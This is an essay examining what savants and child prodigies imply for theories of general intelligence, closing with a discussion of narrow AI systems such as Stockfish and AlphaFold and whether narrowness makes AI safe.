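People with low IQs can have outstanding skills, but a higher IQ might still help. O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, tested ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs named weekdays more accurately and knew more of the calendar's regularities, so the researchers concluded that the talent depends on intelligence. Accuracy, speed and the range of years also correlated closely with scores on Digit Symbol, a timed subtest in which people copy the symbols paired with digits. The savants' block design scores were unexceptional, which does not fit well with the theory that a focus on detail produces calendar skills.

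In their first group experiment, in 1984, Hermelin and O'Connor found no correlation between eight savants' IQs and how quickly they gave correct answers. They warned that eight people were too few to show that the skill was independent of IQ. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study that small would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The two studies don't really conflict, since the later one linked IQ to accuracy and calendar knowledge, and speed to Digit Symbol scores.

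A sample of ten is also small. With that few people, only a correlation above about 0.63 is statistically significant, and a measured correlation of 0.65 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from just above zero to about 0.9. There are also exceptions, such as DG, who had half of RN's IQ but was slightly more accurate in the years he knew best. The later study is still the better evidence of the two, and it agrees with Pring's observation that savants with higher IQs tend to perform better.

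This result is often taken as support for general intelligence, but the more a skill depends on *g*, the harder it is to explain a person who has the skill and an IQ of 50. However, the correlation among savants may not match the skill's *g* loading in the whole population. IQ could also matter simply because savants with higher IQs found the experimenters' questions easier to follow.

### Does IQ understate ability in autism?

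All of this assumes that the IQ scores are accurate measures of intelligence. Each Wechsler subtest has its own spoken instructions, and several require spoken answers. Raven's matrices need hardly any spoken instructions and no spoken answers. Many psychologists consider Raven's the best single test of general intelligence, and most people score about equally well on both tests.

Autistic people often score higher on Raven's Matrices than on Wechsler tests. In 2007, Michelle Dawson and other researchers in Montreal compared the two tests in autistic children and adults whose Wechsler IQs ranged from 40 to 125. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* (Soulières, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) recounts that they scored 30 percentile points higher on Raven's on average, while people without autism showed no such gap. Among the 38 autistic children, some had gaps of more than 70 points.

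Percentile gains can mislead because each percentile point covers more IQ points at the bottom of the scale than in the middle. Moving from the 35th percentile to the 65th is a gain of about 12 IQ points, while moving from the 2nd to the 32nd is a gain of about 24. If the person in Howlin's study with an IQ of 64 scored 30 percentile points higher on Raven's, that score would be equivalent to an IQ of about 92. The chance of that person's block design score would then be about 1 in 420 rather than 1 in 700,000.

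This finding matters to the argument, and other researchers have repeated it with some limits. Charman and colleagues found higher Raven's than Wechsler scores in a large population-based sample of autistic schoolchildren. Bölte and colleagues found a relative advantage on Raven's only in autistic people whose Wechsler IQ was under 85. That limit is less of a problem here because the dispute is about savants with low IQs. A third study compared autistic children with others who had similar vocabulary and block design scores. The autistic children did better on a few harder Raven's problems, but the difference could have been chance.

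Soulières and colleagues then tested people with Asperger syndrome, who had started speaking at the usual age. The 32 adults averaged the 74th percentile on Raven's and the 47th on the Wechsler scales. This 27-point gap was only 15 points larger than the comparison group's 12-point gap. The paper's table of participants puts the Asperger adults' Raven's average at the 68th percentile, which would reduce that difference to about 9 points. The 25 children with Asperger syndrome averaged the 59th percentile on Raven's and the 52nd on the Wechsler scales, and their gap was not reliably larger than other children's.

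Soulières and colleagues argued that a high Raven's score means the same thing in an autistic person as in anyone else, because the problems that autistic children got wrong most often were almost exactly the ones that other children got wrong, with a correlation of 0.96. This argument is weaker than it looks, because problems with more shapes and rules are harder by almost any method. Two groups could find the same problems hard and still solve them differently.

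There is some evidence that autistic people rely more on perception to solve Raven's problems. In one brain-scanning study, they solved the problems as accurately as other people with the same Wechsler IQ and up to 42 per cent faster, with more activity in visual areas and less in part of the frontal lobes. Their Raven's scores also tend to match their scores on block design, even when all their other Wechsler subtest scores are lower. These best scores may reflect their real intelligence. Alternatively, good perception may raise scores on both tests, in which case Raven's overstates general ability in autism, much as the Wechsler scales understate it. Both explanations are probably partly true, and Raven's is surely the fairer test for somebody who hardly speaks.

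The savants M.A., Peter and FC did well on Raven's, a nonverbal reasoning test. But the eight-year-old with a gift for arithmetic did as badly on it as on the IQ test, so language difficulties alone can't explain his low IQ.

A single test may also be an unstable measure of intelligence. The introduction to *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV*, a paper on two editions of the Wechsler test for children, notes that autistic children's scores vary between tests and over time, and that scores are less stable among less able children. If a savant's only IQ score is a low one from childhood, it may be low because of the day or the test used.

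### Inspection time in groups

Inspection time might settle the matter because the task needs little language or knowledge. In *Binet's Error*, Anderson (2017) put its correlation with IQ at around 0.5 in the general population, with quicker people scoring higher. That is high for a task in which people just compare two lines. Some psychologists explain the correlation by comparing brains to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. Anderson, who had also tested M.A., stressed that evidence for this idea depends on everyone doing the task in the same way.

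*High 'intelligence', low 'IQ'?* (Scheuffgen, Happé and colleagues, 2000) was the first study of inspection time in a group of autistic children. The children had an average IQ of about 82 but were as fast as typical children whose IQs were about 25 points higher. If IQ and inspection speed correlate at 0.5, the autistic children should have been about 0.8 standard deviations slower. They were also faster than children with similar IQs who had an intellectual disability but not autism.

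Wallace and colleagues tried to repeat this with 23 autistic children and 25 others, with average IQs of 96 and 98. The children watched a space invader with two antennae appear on a screen and hide behind a bush, then said whether the antennae were the same length. The groups were about equally fast, at 41 and 43 milliseconds. In the comparison group, children with higher IQs were faster, with a correlation of −0.59 between IQ and time. In the autistic group, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.08.

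Wallace and colleagues concluded that autistic people's minds are organised differently, but the difference between the two correlations was only just significant. It shrinks when the correlations are calculated from the children's ranks, which gives extreme scores less weight. The correlations are then −0.46 and −0.10, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in five. The test was also too coarse to measure small differences well, because the screen could change the display time only in steps of 14 milliseconds and a typical child's result was about three steps long.

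Barbeau, Soulières and colleagues (2013) found in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence III* that autistic people's inspection times were 31 per cent shorter than those of other people with the same Wechsler IQ. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared people with the same Raven's score. People with Asperger syndrome had no such advantage.

So inspection time agrees with Raven's but not with the Wechsler scales. This may be because the Wechsler scales miss something. It may also be because judging the length of two lines that flash past is a visual task, and if autistic people have better perception, they could be fast at it without being fast at thinking in general. Wallace and colleagues suggested comparing inspection time with other tests of an eye for detail, which would help to separate the two explanations.

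One attempt to repeat the finding in people of low ability was unsuccessful. *Do Measures of Crystallized Intelligence Lie on ASD?*, an autism conference abstract, reports preliminary results in which autistic participants were not significantly faster than participants with an intellectual disability. In both groups, faster people did better on a version of Raven's. The abstract presents these results as support for Scheuffgen's theory, which seems too favorable an interpretation.

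Scheuffgen and colleagues suggested that autistic children's basic capacity to process information was intact. They did not take this to mean that the children were unimpaired, because they thought people need social insight to turn this capacity into the knowledge and skills that IQ tests measure. A child who learns little from other people could still learn a great deal from a calendar or a piano.

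If so, an autistic savant's skill and fast inspection time might both reflect that person's capacity better than IQ does. M.A., for example, was as fast as a typical university student. Young also found that savants' relatives were more intelligent than population norms would predict. This fits the idea, although families who volunteer for a study may be unusual. On this view, such savants are only weak evidence against a general factor based on speed.

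### Child prodigies

Child prodigies reach a professional standard, usually in the same kinds of rule-bound fields as savants, but without a general impairment. If unusual skills required very high general intelligence, prodigies should have very high IQs.

*Child prodigy* (Ruthsatz and Urbach, 2012) reports test results for eight prodigies, mostly musicians, along with a painter and a mathematician. Two had switched from music to another field, one to cooking and the other to art. Seven took a full intelligence test, and their IQs ranged from 108 to 147, with an average of 128. Three of the eight had been diagnosed with autism.

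Their most consistent strength was working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one task, they listened to several sentences and then repeated the last word of each. In another, they watched the examiner tap out a sequence and reproduced it. All eight scored between 138 and 152 on a scale where the average is 100. Fewer than one person in 150 scores 138 or higher.

Working memory is one of the five parts of that IQ test, so their working memory scores raised their IQs. The group averaged about 118 on the other four parts. A 15-year-old jazz violinist had an IQ of 108 and a working memory score of 149, but a visual-spatial score of 71. Assuming the same loading of 0.7, about 1 in 39,000 people with his IQ would have a working memory score that high. The painter, who began at 13 and was selling pictures for thousands of dollars by 19, had a visual-spatial score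 of only 88. Such uneven profiles evidently also occur in people without low IQs, and a standard spatial test seems to be a poor predictor of painting ability.

Ruthsatz and Urbach found their prodigies mainly through television, the internet and referrals, and did not give the intelligence test to a comparison group. Musicians memorise music for years, so a good memory might come from their training. *What Makes Musical Prodigies?* (Marion-St-Onge, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 current or former musical prodigies with 35 musicians who had similar amounts of training and 16 people who were not musicians, using tests of IQ, working memory, personality and autistic traits.

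The only psychological trait that set the prodigies apart was how often they became completely absorbed while practising. They had also practised more as children, averaging about 4,560 hours by the age of 14, compared with 2,030 for other musicians who had started equally young. Practice helps to explain the prodigies as a group, but around half had practised no more than their peers, and one had become a prodigy after only 187 hours.

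This makes the claim about working memory doubtful, at least for musicians. It may still matter that the prodigies Ruthsatz and Urbach tested were good at remembering spoken words and tapped sequences, which have little to do with cooking or painting. The calendar savants Heavey tested remembered more than other people only when the material concerned the calendar. If both findings hold up, a prodigy's memory helps with many kinds of learning, while a savant's helps mainly with subjects the savant already knows.

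## How theories of intelligence account for savants

A good theory of intelligence should explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It should also explain savants such as the pianist NP, whose IQ was about 60. Most theories explain one of these much better than the other.

### Separate intelligences and separate skills

Savants fit most easily into the theory of multiple intelligences, which Howard Gardner published in 1983. Gardner proposed that people have seven intelligences, including musical, spatial, linguistic and logical-mathematical, and that each develops separately and depends on its own system in the brain. He counted savants as evidence for this, because a musical savant looks like someone with one intelligence intact and most of the others impaired.

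But savant skills don't match Gardner's intelligences very well. DG was superb at naming the weekday of a given date but in the bottom tenth for arithmetic, though both presumably need logical-mathematical intelligence. The skills may also be less separate than the theory implies. Young sent questionnaires to the parents of the 51 people in the thesis, and all but one of the 39 who replied reported that their child had more than one special skill. The average was 4.4, and people whose best skill was more outstanding tended to have more skills. Heavey, however, thought that savants rarely have more than one talent. Young's figure is higher partly because parents could count a skill that was special only by their child's own standards.

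Gardner's theory has more trouble explaining test scores in ordinary people. If the intelligences are separate, a person's vocabulary shouldn't predict how well that person copies patterns with blocks, but it does. Gardner attributes these correlations to skill at taking tests, such as performing well under pressure. That skill could raise all of someone's scores a little, but it doesn't explain why some tests have much higher loadings on *g* than others when all of them put people under similar pressure, or why IQ scores help predict job performance.

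Michael Howe rejected general intelligence and argued that all human skills are independent. He thought test scores correlate because the tests share some elements and because personal traits affect all of them. In his view, savants show an extreme form of a separation that exists in everyone, and other people's skills are more even because they are better at applying what they learn in one area to another. This explanation fits the evidence that savants' knowledge often stays within their field. But being better than others at carrying skills between areas seems a lot like having a general ability.

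### Theories with a general factor at the top

The British psychologist Philip Vernon arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, a broad verbal ability and a broad spatial and practical ability below it, and many narrower abilities below those. This hierarchy describes ordinary test scores well because nearly all tests correlate with each other, and similar tests correlate more strongly.

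Nettelbeck and Young rejected Vernon's model because, they argued, it doesn't allow for high skill independent of general intelligence. This seems too strict, since nothing in a hierarchy limits how far a narrow ability can rise above *g*. A strong spatial ability could also raise several spatial scores at once, which would make some savants' profiles less improbable than in a model with only one common factor. The model's real weakness is that it only sorts test scores and doesn't explain how NP became so good at music.

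A hierarchy may not explain the correlations either. Kovacs and Conway (2016) pointed out in *Process Overlap Theory* that when all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists can, by mathematical necessity, extract a general factor, *g*. Finding *g* therefore adds nothing to the finding that the tests correlate. To explain the correlations, psychologists have to identify something real that *g* stands for.

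Raymond Cattell and John Horn developed a model without a single factor at the top. It separates fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they gain by applying fluid intelligence to their experience. Horn added other broad abilities, including memory, vision and hearing. Under this model, a savant could have a good memory and a good ear without much fluid intelligence. But if people gain knowledge by using fluid intelligence, it is odd that DG, with an IQ of 52, learned most of the dates of 1993 in under three weeks. The model also doesn't explain why the broad abilities correlate with each other.

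Hermelin and O'Connor took a position between Howe's and the hierarchical theorists'. They thought a savant's talent works separately from general intelligence, but that general intelligence limits what the savant can achieve with it, so no savant is likely to become a Mozart or a Picasso. The evidence is mixed. According to Heavey, calendar savants with higher IQs could cover a wider range of years. But among savant artists, judges who did not know who had made each drawing gave the highest ratings to the work of those with the lowest non-verbal IQs.

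### Anderson's processor and the modules that bypass it

Mike Anderson, who had tested the prime-number calculator M.A., published a theory in 1992 that keeps a single cause of general intelligence but exempts some abilities from it. As Heavey described it, the mind has three kinds of parts:

- a basic processing mechanism, which carries out all deliberate thinking and is faster in some people than in others
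- two specific processors, one verbal and one visual and spatial, which produce methods for solving problems
- modules, which do jobs such as seeing or decoding speech without using the basic mechanism

Suppose a woman has to imagine rotating a shape. Her spatial processor produces a method, and her basic mechanism carries out the steps. If the mechanism is slow, she can use only simple methods, however good her spatial processor is. A slow mechanism limits her in the same way on a verbal puzzle, so her scores on the two tasks will tend to be similar. She can still see the shape as well as anyone, because a module handles seeing.

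Anderson took the idea of modules from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who published his account in 1983. A Fodor module deals with one kind of information, works fast, is built into the brain and operates whether or not the person wants it to. It is also "encapsulated", which means the person's other knowledge cannot affect it. In a well-known illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them.

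Savant skills are not modules in Fodor's sense. Naming the weekday for a given date is fast and concerns one kind of information, but knowledge of the modern calendar is not innate. A savant skill might still depend on a module, as drawing depends on vision. Hermelin and O'Connor used the word more loosely, for any ability with its own separate mental processes. Smith and Tsimpli used it in a sense closer to Fodor's when they claimed that Christopher had an intact language module.

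Anderson proposed that in savants, widespread brain damage spared one of the three kinds of parts in his theory. He suggested that calendar savants have a slow basic mechanism but a specific processor, probably the spatial one, powerful enough to produce methods simple enough for the slow mechanism to carry out. If so, savants with a faster basic mechanism should still be quicker. Young found that, among nine calendar savants, those with shorter inspection times did name weekdays faster, while IQ did not predict their speed.

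Musical and artistic skills are harder to explain. Heavey inferred that they would depend on spared modules, and thought this could explain why the savant artists with lower IQs drew better. But if modules simply bypass the basic mechanism, IQ and drawing ability should be unrelated. The negative correlation needs a further explanation. Perhaps severely impaired people have to draw exceptionally well before anyone notices their talent.

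A deeper problem is that Anderson's modules are supposed to work about equally well in everyone who has them intact. A spared visual module would therefore give a savant ordinary vision, which most people have without being able to draw like Nadia. Young described a second kind of module in the theory, which includes long-term memory and skills that have become automatic through practice. These modules help explain exceptional skill, but much of the explanation then relies on practice.

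Young also found that people with higher IQs and shorter inspection times tended to have more outstanding skills. She concluded that someone may need an intact module to acquire a skill, but that general ability affects how far the skill develops. This finding needs repeating with independent judges, because Young ranked the skills herself and had probably seen the test results.

Anderson's theory best explains savants who think quickly but have low IQs. For example, damage to the module for understanding other people's minds could lower scores on many Wechsler subtests without slowing the basic mechanism. Two of the three most prodigious savants in Young's thesis made only one mistake on Raven's matrices. If that test measures their intelligence fairly, they have good general intelligence and a specific impairment. Measuring NP's inspection time would help show whether the same is true of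 him.

### Detterman's system of parts

The American psychologist Douglas Detterman explained *g* as the product of a system of distinct mental parts, such as those that take in, hold and retrieve information, rather than of a single master process. A difficult test uses many of these parts, so two difficult tests nearly always share some. People differ in how well each part works, and a weak part can lower a person's score on each test that uses it, so scores on tests that share parts correlate.

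A savant could be someone in whom a widely used part of the mind works badly while others work well. In a later version of the theory, an "executive" part controls short-term memory but not long-term memory, so a savant with a poor executive could still have a good store of facts. However, Young pointed out that new facts must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. DG would have needed some way to get the calendar into long-term memory despite the damaged executive. The theory also describes simple operations such as retrieval, whereas improvising at the piano is a complicated skill that uses many of them.

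Nettelbeck and Young judged that the theories of Cattell and Horn, Anderson, and Detterman each explained some but not all features of savants. They identified in savants a sound long-term memory with a narrow focus and a specific aptitude, meaning memory and thinking dedicated to one ability. They proposed combining Anderson's theory with Detterman's. Detterman's system would explain *g* without Anderson's single mechanism, and specific aptitudes, similar to Anderson's modules, would explain the savant's skill.

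The combination can explain both the correlations and savants, which neither Gardner's nor Vernon's theory does. But saying that a calendar savant has an aptitude for calendars only labels his skill, unless the aptitude also predicts something else about him, such as how quickly he would learn another repeating pattern.

### Whether savant skills count as intelligent

Nettelbeck and Young also concluded that savant skills "are not intelligent", and accused Gardner of overstating their relevance and ignoring the clear evidence for a general factor. In her thesis, Young had argued that a theory of intelligence only has to explain abilities that we consider intelligent. She excluded savant skills because she considered them rigid and uncreative.

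Defining every outstanding skill in a person with a low IQ as unintelligent protects *g* from counterevidence, because no savant could then show that low general intelligence is compatible with high intelligence of another kind. Part of Young's argument is circular in this way. She thought a good memory for facts could not be part of intelligence, because people with low general ability can have one. Yet the Wechsler scales include digit span and general knowledge questions. If remembering things raises a person's IQ, it seems unfair to ignore it when a savant does it much better.

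A better argument for not counting savant skills as intelligence is that they are inflexible. Young's calendar savants often kept to their usual methods even when a regularity in the calendar would have made them faster, and most of the savants in the thesis showed little flexibility on a creativity test. We can check for flexibility without mentioning IQ by asking whether someone can use what they know to deal with something new. DG and the savant musicians who improvised could do this, so "not intelligent" fairly describes some savant skills but not all.

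### Tests that correlate without a common cause

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that two tests correlate to the extent that they draw on the same small, unrelated mental processes. This explanation is known as "sampling" theory.

Suppose, for example, that memory, visualising and planning vary equally from person to person and are unrelated. Drawing a scene from memory uses memory and visualising, finding a way through a maze uses visualising and planning, and retelling a story in order uses memory and planning. Each test score is the sum of the two processes used. Any two tests share one process, which accounts for half the variance of each, so they correlate at 0.5. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find a general factor with a loading of 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) on every test, although no process affects all three tests.

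Now suppose that a boy is 1.5 standard deviations above average in memory and visualising but 4.5 below average in planning.

| Test | Processes | The boy's score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a scene from memory | Memory and visualising | 2.1 above average |
| Finding a way through a maze | Visualising and planning | 2.1 below average |
| Retelling a story in order | Memory and planning | 2.1 below average |

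A person who draws well but plans very badly looks like a savant artist. Ordinary variation would hardly ever make someone so bad at planning, but a brain injury or a developmental condition might. Thomson's theory is about ordinary test scores, so applying it to savants is an inference. Applied this way, the theory suggests that savants have lost a process that most tests require but their skill does not.

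*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, lists three objections that critics have made to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should sample few processes. Second, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to have much in common. Third, brain damage can impair some abilities and spare others, whereas the theory supposedly predicts that it will lower them all. The first two objections are more serious than the third, which depends on how the tests use the processes. The example shows this, since the boy's poor planning did not affect his drawing.

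Test scores alone cannot settle whether Thomson or Spearman was right. Kovacs and Conway cited a mathematical proof that no statistical method can tell the two theories apart. If the theories make identical predictions for ordinary people, they also predict that the same number of people will have one very high score by chance. They make different predictions about what happens when one process is badly impaired, so savants and patients with brain damage are useful for comparing them.

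### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. In a healthy lake, clean water, plants and fish can all help sustain one another, so measurements of them would correlate across many lakes even without a single "lake factor". Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better ways of solving problems, and those methods use memory more efficiently.

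In the simplest version of their model, each ability grows until it reaches this level:

final level = own resources + (strength of links × sum of the other abilities' levels)

If two abilities are linked with a strength of 0.5, a child with resources of 10 in each reaches 20 in both. A child with resources of 12 in music and 10 in language reaches 22.7 in music and 21.3 in language. The extra musical resources raise language too, so across many children the two abilities will correlate even if their resources are unrelated.

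Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the abilities had unrelated resources and no links, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every ability helped every other slightly, with a link strength of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single general factor fitted the results. Weakening only the links between groups of abilities made the model resemble Gardner's separate intelligences.

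Van der Maas and colleagues pointed out that mutualism could explain why brain damage in an adult can destroy one ability without affecting another. The two abilities may have helped each other develop in childhood but no longer need each other. This is a reasonable reply to the lesion evidence that Protzko and Colom used against theories of this kind.

This explanation does not work for most savants, whose abilities were uneven from childhood. In the simulation, an average ability had resources of 3 but reached a level of 12 because the other abilities helped it. Without help it would have stopped at 3, so it would have needed four times the resources to reach 12. These numbers are arbitrary, and applying them to savants is again an inference, but they suggest that a savant's skill must get something else in place of the usual help. Years of absorption in a subject could provide it. Van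 der Maas and colleagues also allowed for some competition between abilities, since someone who becomes an expert at chess may have no time to specialise in anything else.

*The Wiring of Intelligence* later proposed a theory of how intelligence develops within one person, rather than how it differs between people. It treats intelligence as a network in which new facts and procedures become connected as a person develops. On this view, a calendar savant might have dense connections between dates and few from dates to anything else. That would fit Heavey's finding that calendar savants' superior memory was limited to the calendar.

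### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a modern theory related to Thomson's. It holds that every test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as words or shapes, and that nearly all tests also use some of the same executive processes, which control attention and keep information in mind. Burgoyne (2022) explained that the shared processes make scores on all tests correlate, while the specific processes make scores on similar tests correlate more strongly.

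In this theory, *g* describes differences between people and is not an ability that anyone has. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a man called John. If he has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at imagining how shapes look when they turn, but it does not follow that he uses the same general intelligence for both. The last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. *What Is IQ?* extends this to test scores, treating IQ as an index that summarises several abilities instead of a measure of one underlying ability.

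If IQ is only an index, NP's score of about 60 could not have held back his music, any more than a low average mark can make a pupil bad at French. Weakness in a particular process that music requires could hold him back. This is an inference about savants, but it can be tested. A savant with very poor attention and working memory should do well only at skills that make few demands on them. Improvising at length while keeping track of the main theme seems to make quite heavy demands, so a savant who did it well despite very poor attention and working memory would be a problem for the theory.

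A published reply by a supporter of *g*, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016), presents process overlap theory as an addition to *g* theory rather than an alternative to *g*. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, denied that *g* was a mental process. He wrote that researchers can discover a process by studying one person but need a group of people to find a factor. On that view, studying a savant can reveal the processes behind *g* but not whether the factor exists.

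### What one-way and two-way dissociations prove

Kovacs and Conway's main evidence against a single general ability is that brain damage can impair verbal abilities and spare spatial ones, or do the reverse. Psychologists call this a double dissociation. If people used one general ability for both verbal and spatial tasks, an injury should not be able to impair only one of the two.

In a one-way dissociation, people lose the first ability and keep the second, but never the reverse. This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than a two-way dissociation, because the second task may need less of the same ability. A man with a bad back may be able to lift a chair but not a piano, and a single kind of strength explains both results. If another man could lift the piano but not the chair, differences in that one strength could not explain both men.

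A single savant is an unusual case of one-way dissociation, because an easy task can explain why an impaired person does as well as others but not why he does better. NP remembered the Grieg piece far better than a professional pianist did, so he must have had something the professional lacked, either a special aptitude or more practice with that kind of music.

Savants can also form two-way dissociations with each other or with people who are not savants. Nadia drew brilliantly with almost no language, while Christopher learned many languages but did poorly on visual and spatial tests. The reverse of NP's pattern occurs in congenital amusia, in which some people with normal hearing and intelligence cannot recognise a familiar tune.

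Even this does not show that two abilities have nothing in common. In the example with three processes, drawing and storytelling both use memory, but damage to visualising would spoil only drawing, and damage to planning would spoil only storytelling. Defenders of *g* can therefore reply that injuries separate only the narrower abilities below it. Kovacs and Conway accepted that this reply was possible, but thought that so many abilities can be impaired separately that a general ability would explain little.

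For calendar calculation, researchers have no convincing reverse case, which would be an able person who studied calendars as eagerly as DG did and still could not learn them. Most people with high IQs cannot name the weekday of a given date, but only because they have never tried to learn.

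## Machines with one superhuman ability

A few lines of code can calculate the weekday of any date in the modern calendar faster and more accurately than DG or any other savant, but nobody concludes from this that the computer has general intelligence. So a machine can be better than every human at one task without being generally intelligent, and this is also true of some much harder tasks.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a popular framework that rates AI systems on how many tasks they can do and how well they do each one. A system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" if it outperforms more than 90 per cent, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is superhuman at that game but not competent at anything else.

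One such program is enough to prove that a superhuman ability need not come with general intelligence, though some abilities may still require it. A program that wrote better novels than any person would have to know a great deal about how people live, and it is hard to see how it could be useless at everything else.

AlphaGo does not prove that narrow AI systems, which are built for one task or a small family of tasks, will remain the best in each field, or that they are safe because they are narrow, though people sometimes make these claims.

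### A chess engine

Stockfish is a free chess program that is stronger than any human, even on an old or cheap computer. It reads a chess position as one line of text that gives the location of every piece, whose turn it is and a few other facts, such as which castling moves are still allowed. In an example in *Stockfish CLI*, White has just moved the king's pawn two squares. The user gives the program one second, and it returns "c7c5", which means Black should move the pawn on c7 to c5. Human masters often choose the same reply.

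Stockfish finds moves by searching through continuations. At the start of a game each side has 20 possible moves, which makes 400 sequences after one move each, and the number soon becomes far too large to follow every line to the end. The program therefore stops at some depth and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning. It works back from these estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move. It also skips lines that cannot affect the choice. If the opponent could answer a move by winning the program's queen, and the program has already found a safer move, it does not examine the opponent's other replies.

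On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions per second. Its developers trained its neural network on hundreds of billions of positions, which they scored with another chess program, Leela. Along with its move, Stockfish gives a score for the position. A score of 0.0 means that the two sides have equal chances and will almost certainly draw, while 1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning.

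Stockfish can also play a version of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, but it can do little else. Its input format cannot represent a Go board or a question about the weather. Changing the format would not help, because the network's numbers are useful only for judging chess positions. Since version 19, released in September 2026, the program has responded to an invalid position or command by printing "CRITICAL ERROR" and shutting down.

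### A protein-structure predictor

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape determines much of what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

It takes in this order as a string of letters, together with the strings for related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, so two positions that vary together across many related proteins are probably close in space.

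AlphaFold keeps one table for the related proteins and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. Many of these updates involve three positions at a time, because distances must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The system then builds the structure by starting all the amino acids at the same point and moving and turning each one. It feeds the result back in to refine it. The output is the position of every atom except the hydrogens, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

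Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on known protein structures and then on a selection of its own most confident predictions. In 2020 they entered it in a blind test on newly solved, unpublished structures. Its typical error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold is superhuman in a slightly different sense from Stockfish, because it was tested against other computer methods. No person can work out the coordinates of a protein's atoms by looking at the several hundred letters that represent its amino acids. AlphaFold is just as narrow as Stockfish, though. It processes letters only as amino acids, so it would treat the word CHESS as a chain of five.

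If playing chess and predicting shapes are not really intelligent, much as Young argued about savant skills, then a machine can be superhuman at chess without being intelligent, which is the original claim.

### Whether narrow systems are safe

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against building artificial general intelligence and for tools that people can control, including narrow ones. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) make a more technical case for narrow models in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a small language model only on simulations of how beams bend, and argue that engineers can check such a model more thoroughly than one that answers questions about anything.

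This is partly right, since Stockfish cannot deceive anyone or pursue a goal outside chess. But a narrow model can still give a confident wrong answer when asked about something it was not built for. Leitão Filho and colleagues accept that engineers must add a way for the model to decline such questions. *Keep the Future Human* lists "guaranteed control" as a separate ingredient of the tools it recommends.

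A narrow system can also be dangerous because of the person using it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, pointed out that an intelligence can do harm only through what it controls. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done so if he had lived in Switzerland. Someone who wants to do harm already has general intelligence and needs only the missing skill, which narrow software might supply. This seems to refute the claim that narrow systems are safe simply because they are narrow, though it doesn't show that general systems are any safer.

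Sotos also argued that extremely capable narrow software must arrive before superintelligence, because a superintelligence would need the same abilities. This doesn't follow, because a general system could acquire those abilities without anyone first building a separate program for each.

### Calling software a savant

Sotos calls any computing system a "savant" if it greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few fields. The definition covers a pocket calculator as well as a protein-structure predictor. He prefers the word to "narrow superintelligence", which he thinks is long-winded and stretches the meaning of superintelligence.

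Most human savants would not meet this definition. Talented savants do not, and even DG got about one in five familiar dates wrong. The definition also doesn't require the system to be bad at anything it attempts. A human savant does badly on tests that most people can manage, while a calculator can't take those tests.

In the mid-2000s, Subhash Kak's *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* used savants to argue about what machines could never do. Kak wrote that savants' abilities do not fit "the framework of a monolithic mind". His main example was the twins whom Oliver Sacks described exchanging large prime numbers, but that report is too unreliable to support much. His better evidence came from patients with brain damage, some of whom can write but not read. These patients show that a person can lose one ability and keep another, although a defender of *g* could accept that.

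Kak went on to argue that machines cannot match biological intelligence. One of his examples was an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing trees, an ability he said no machine could match, though phones now sort photographs by their content. Another example was protein folding. He cited an estimate that a fast computer would need 10¹²⁷ years to find the shape of a chain of just 100 amino acids, and suggested that nature might use quantum computing to do it in seconds.

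AlphaFold found the shapes of much longer chains on ordinary computers. The estimate assumed that a computer would apply rules of folding, but AlphaFold learned from known structures and from the relatives of each protein. It doesn't explain how a real protein folds so quickly, so Kak could still be right that quantum effects play a part. But he made the common mistake of assuming that if one method is hopeless, a task must need whatever nature uses for it, such as a mind or a brain.

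### What a savant has and an engine lacks

DG could understand a spoken question, read a calendar and decide what to do with his afternoon. He used the same brain to learn the calendar and, later, to memorise highway maps. Nadia had hardly any language at six, but she could see, move around and recognise a picture she wanted to draw. Stockfish has no language, no perception beyond the line of text it receives, and no goals outside the game. DG's range of abilities is much closer to a university professor's than to a chess engine's.

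Leitão Filho and colleagues compare narrow AI with autism more carefully than Sotos does. They start from monotropism, the theory that autistic people concentrate their attention on a few interests while other people spread it over many. They liken this to their beam model, which concentrates all its capacity on one kind of problem. They acknowledge that human attention develops through experience and involves emotion, motivation and a body, while an engineer has to choose a model's speciality.

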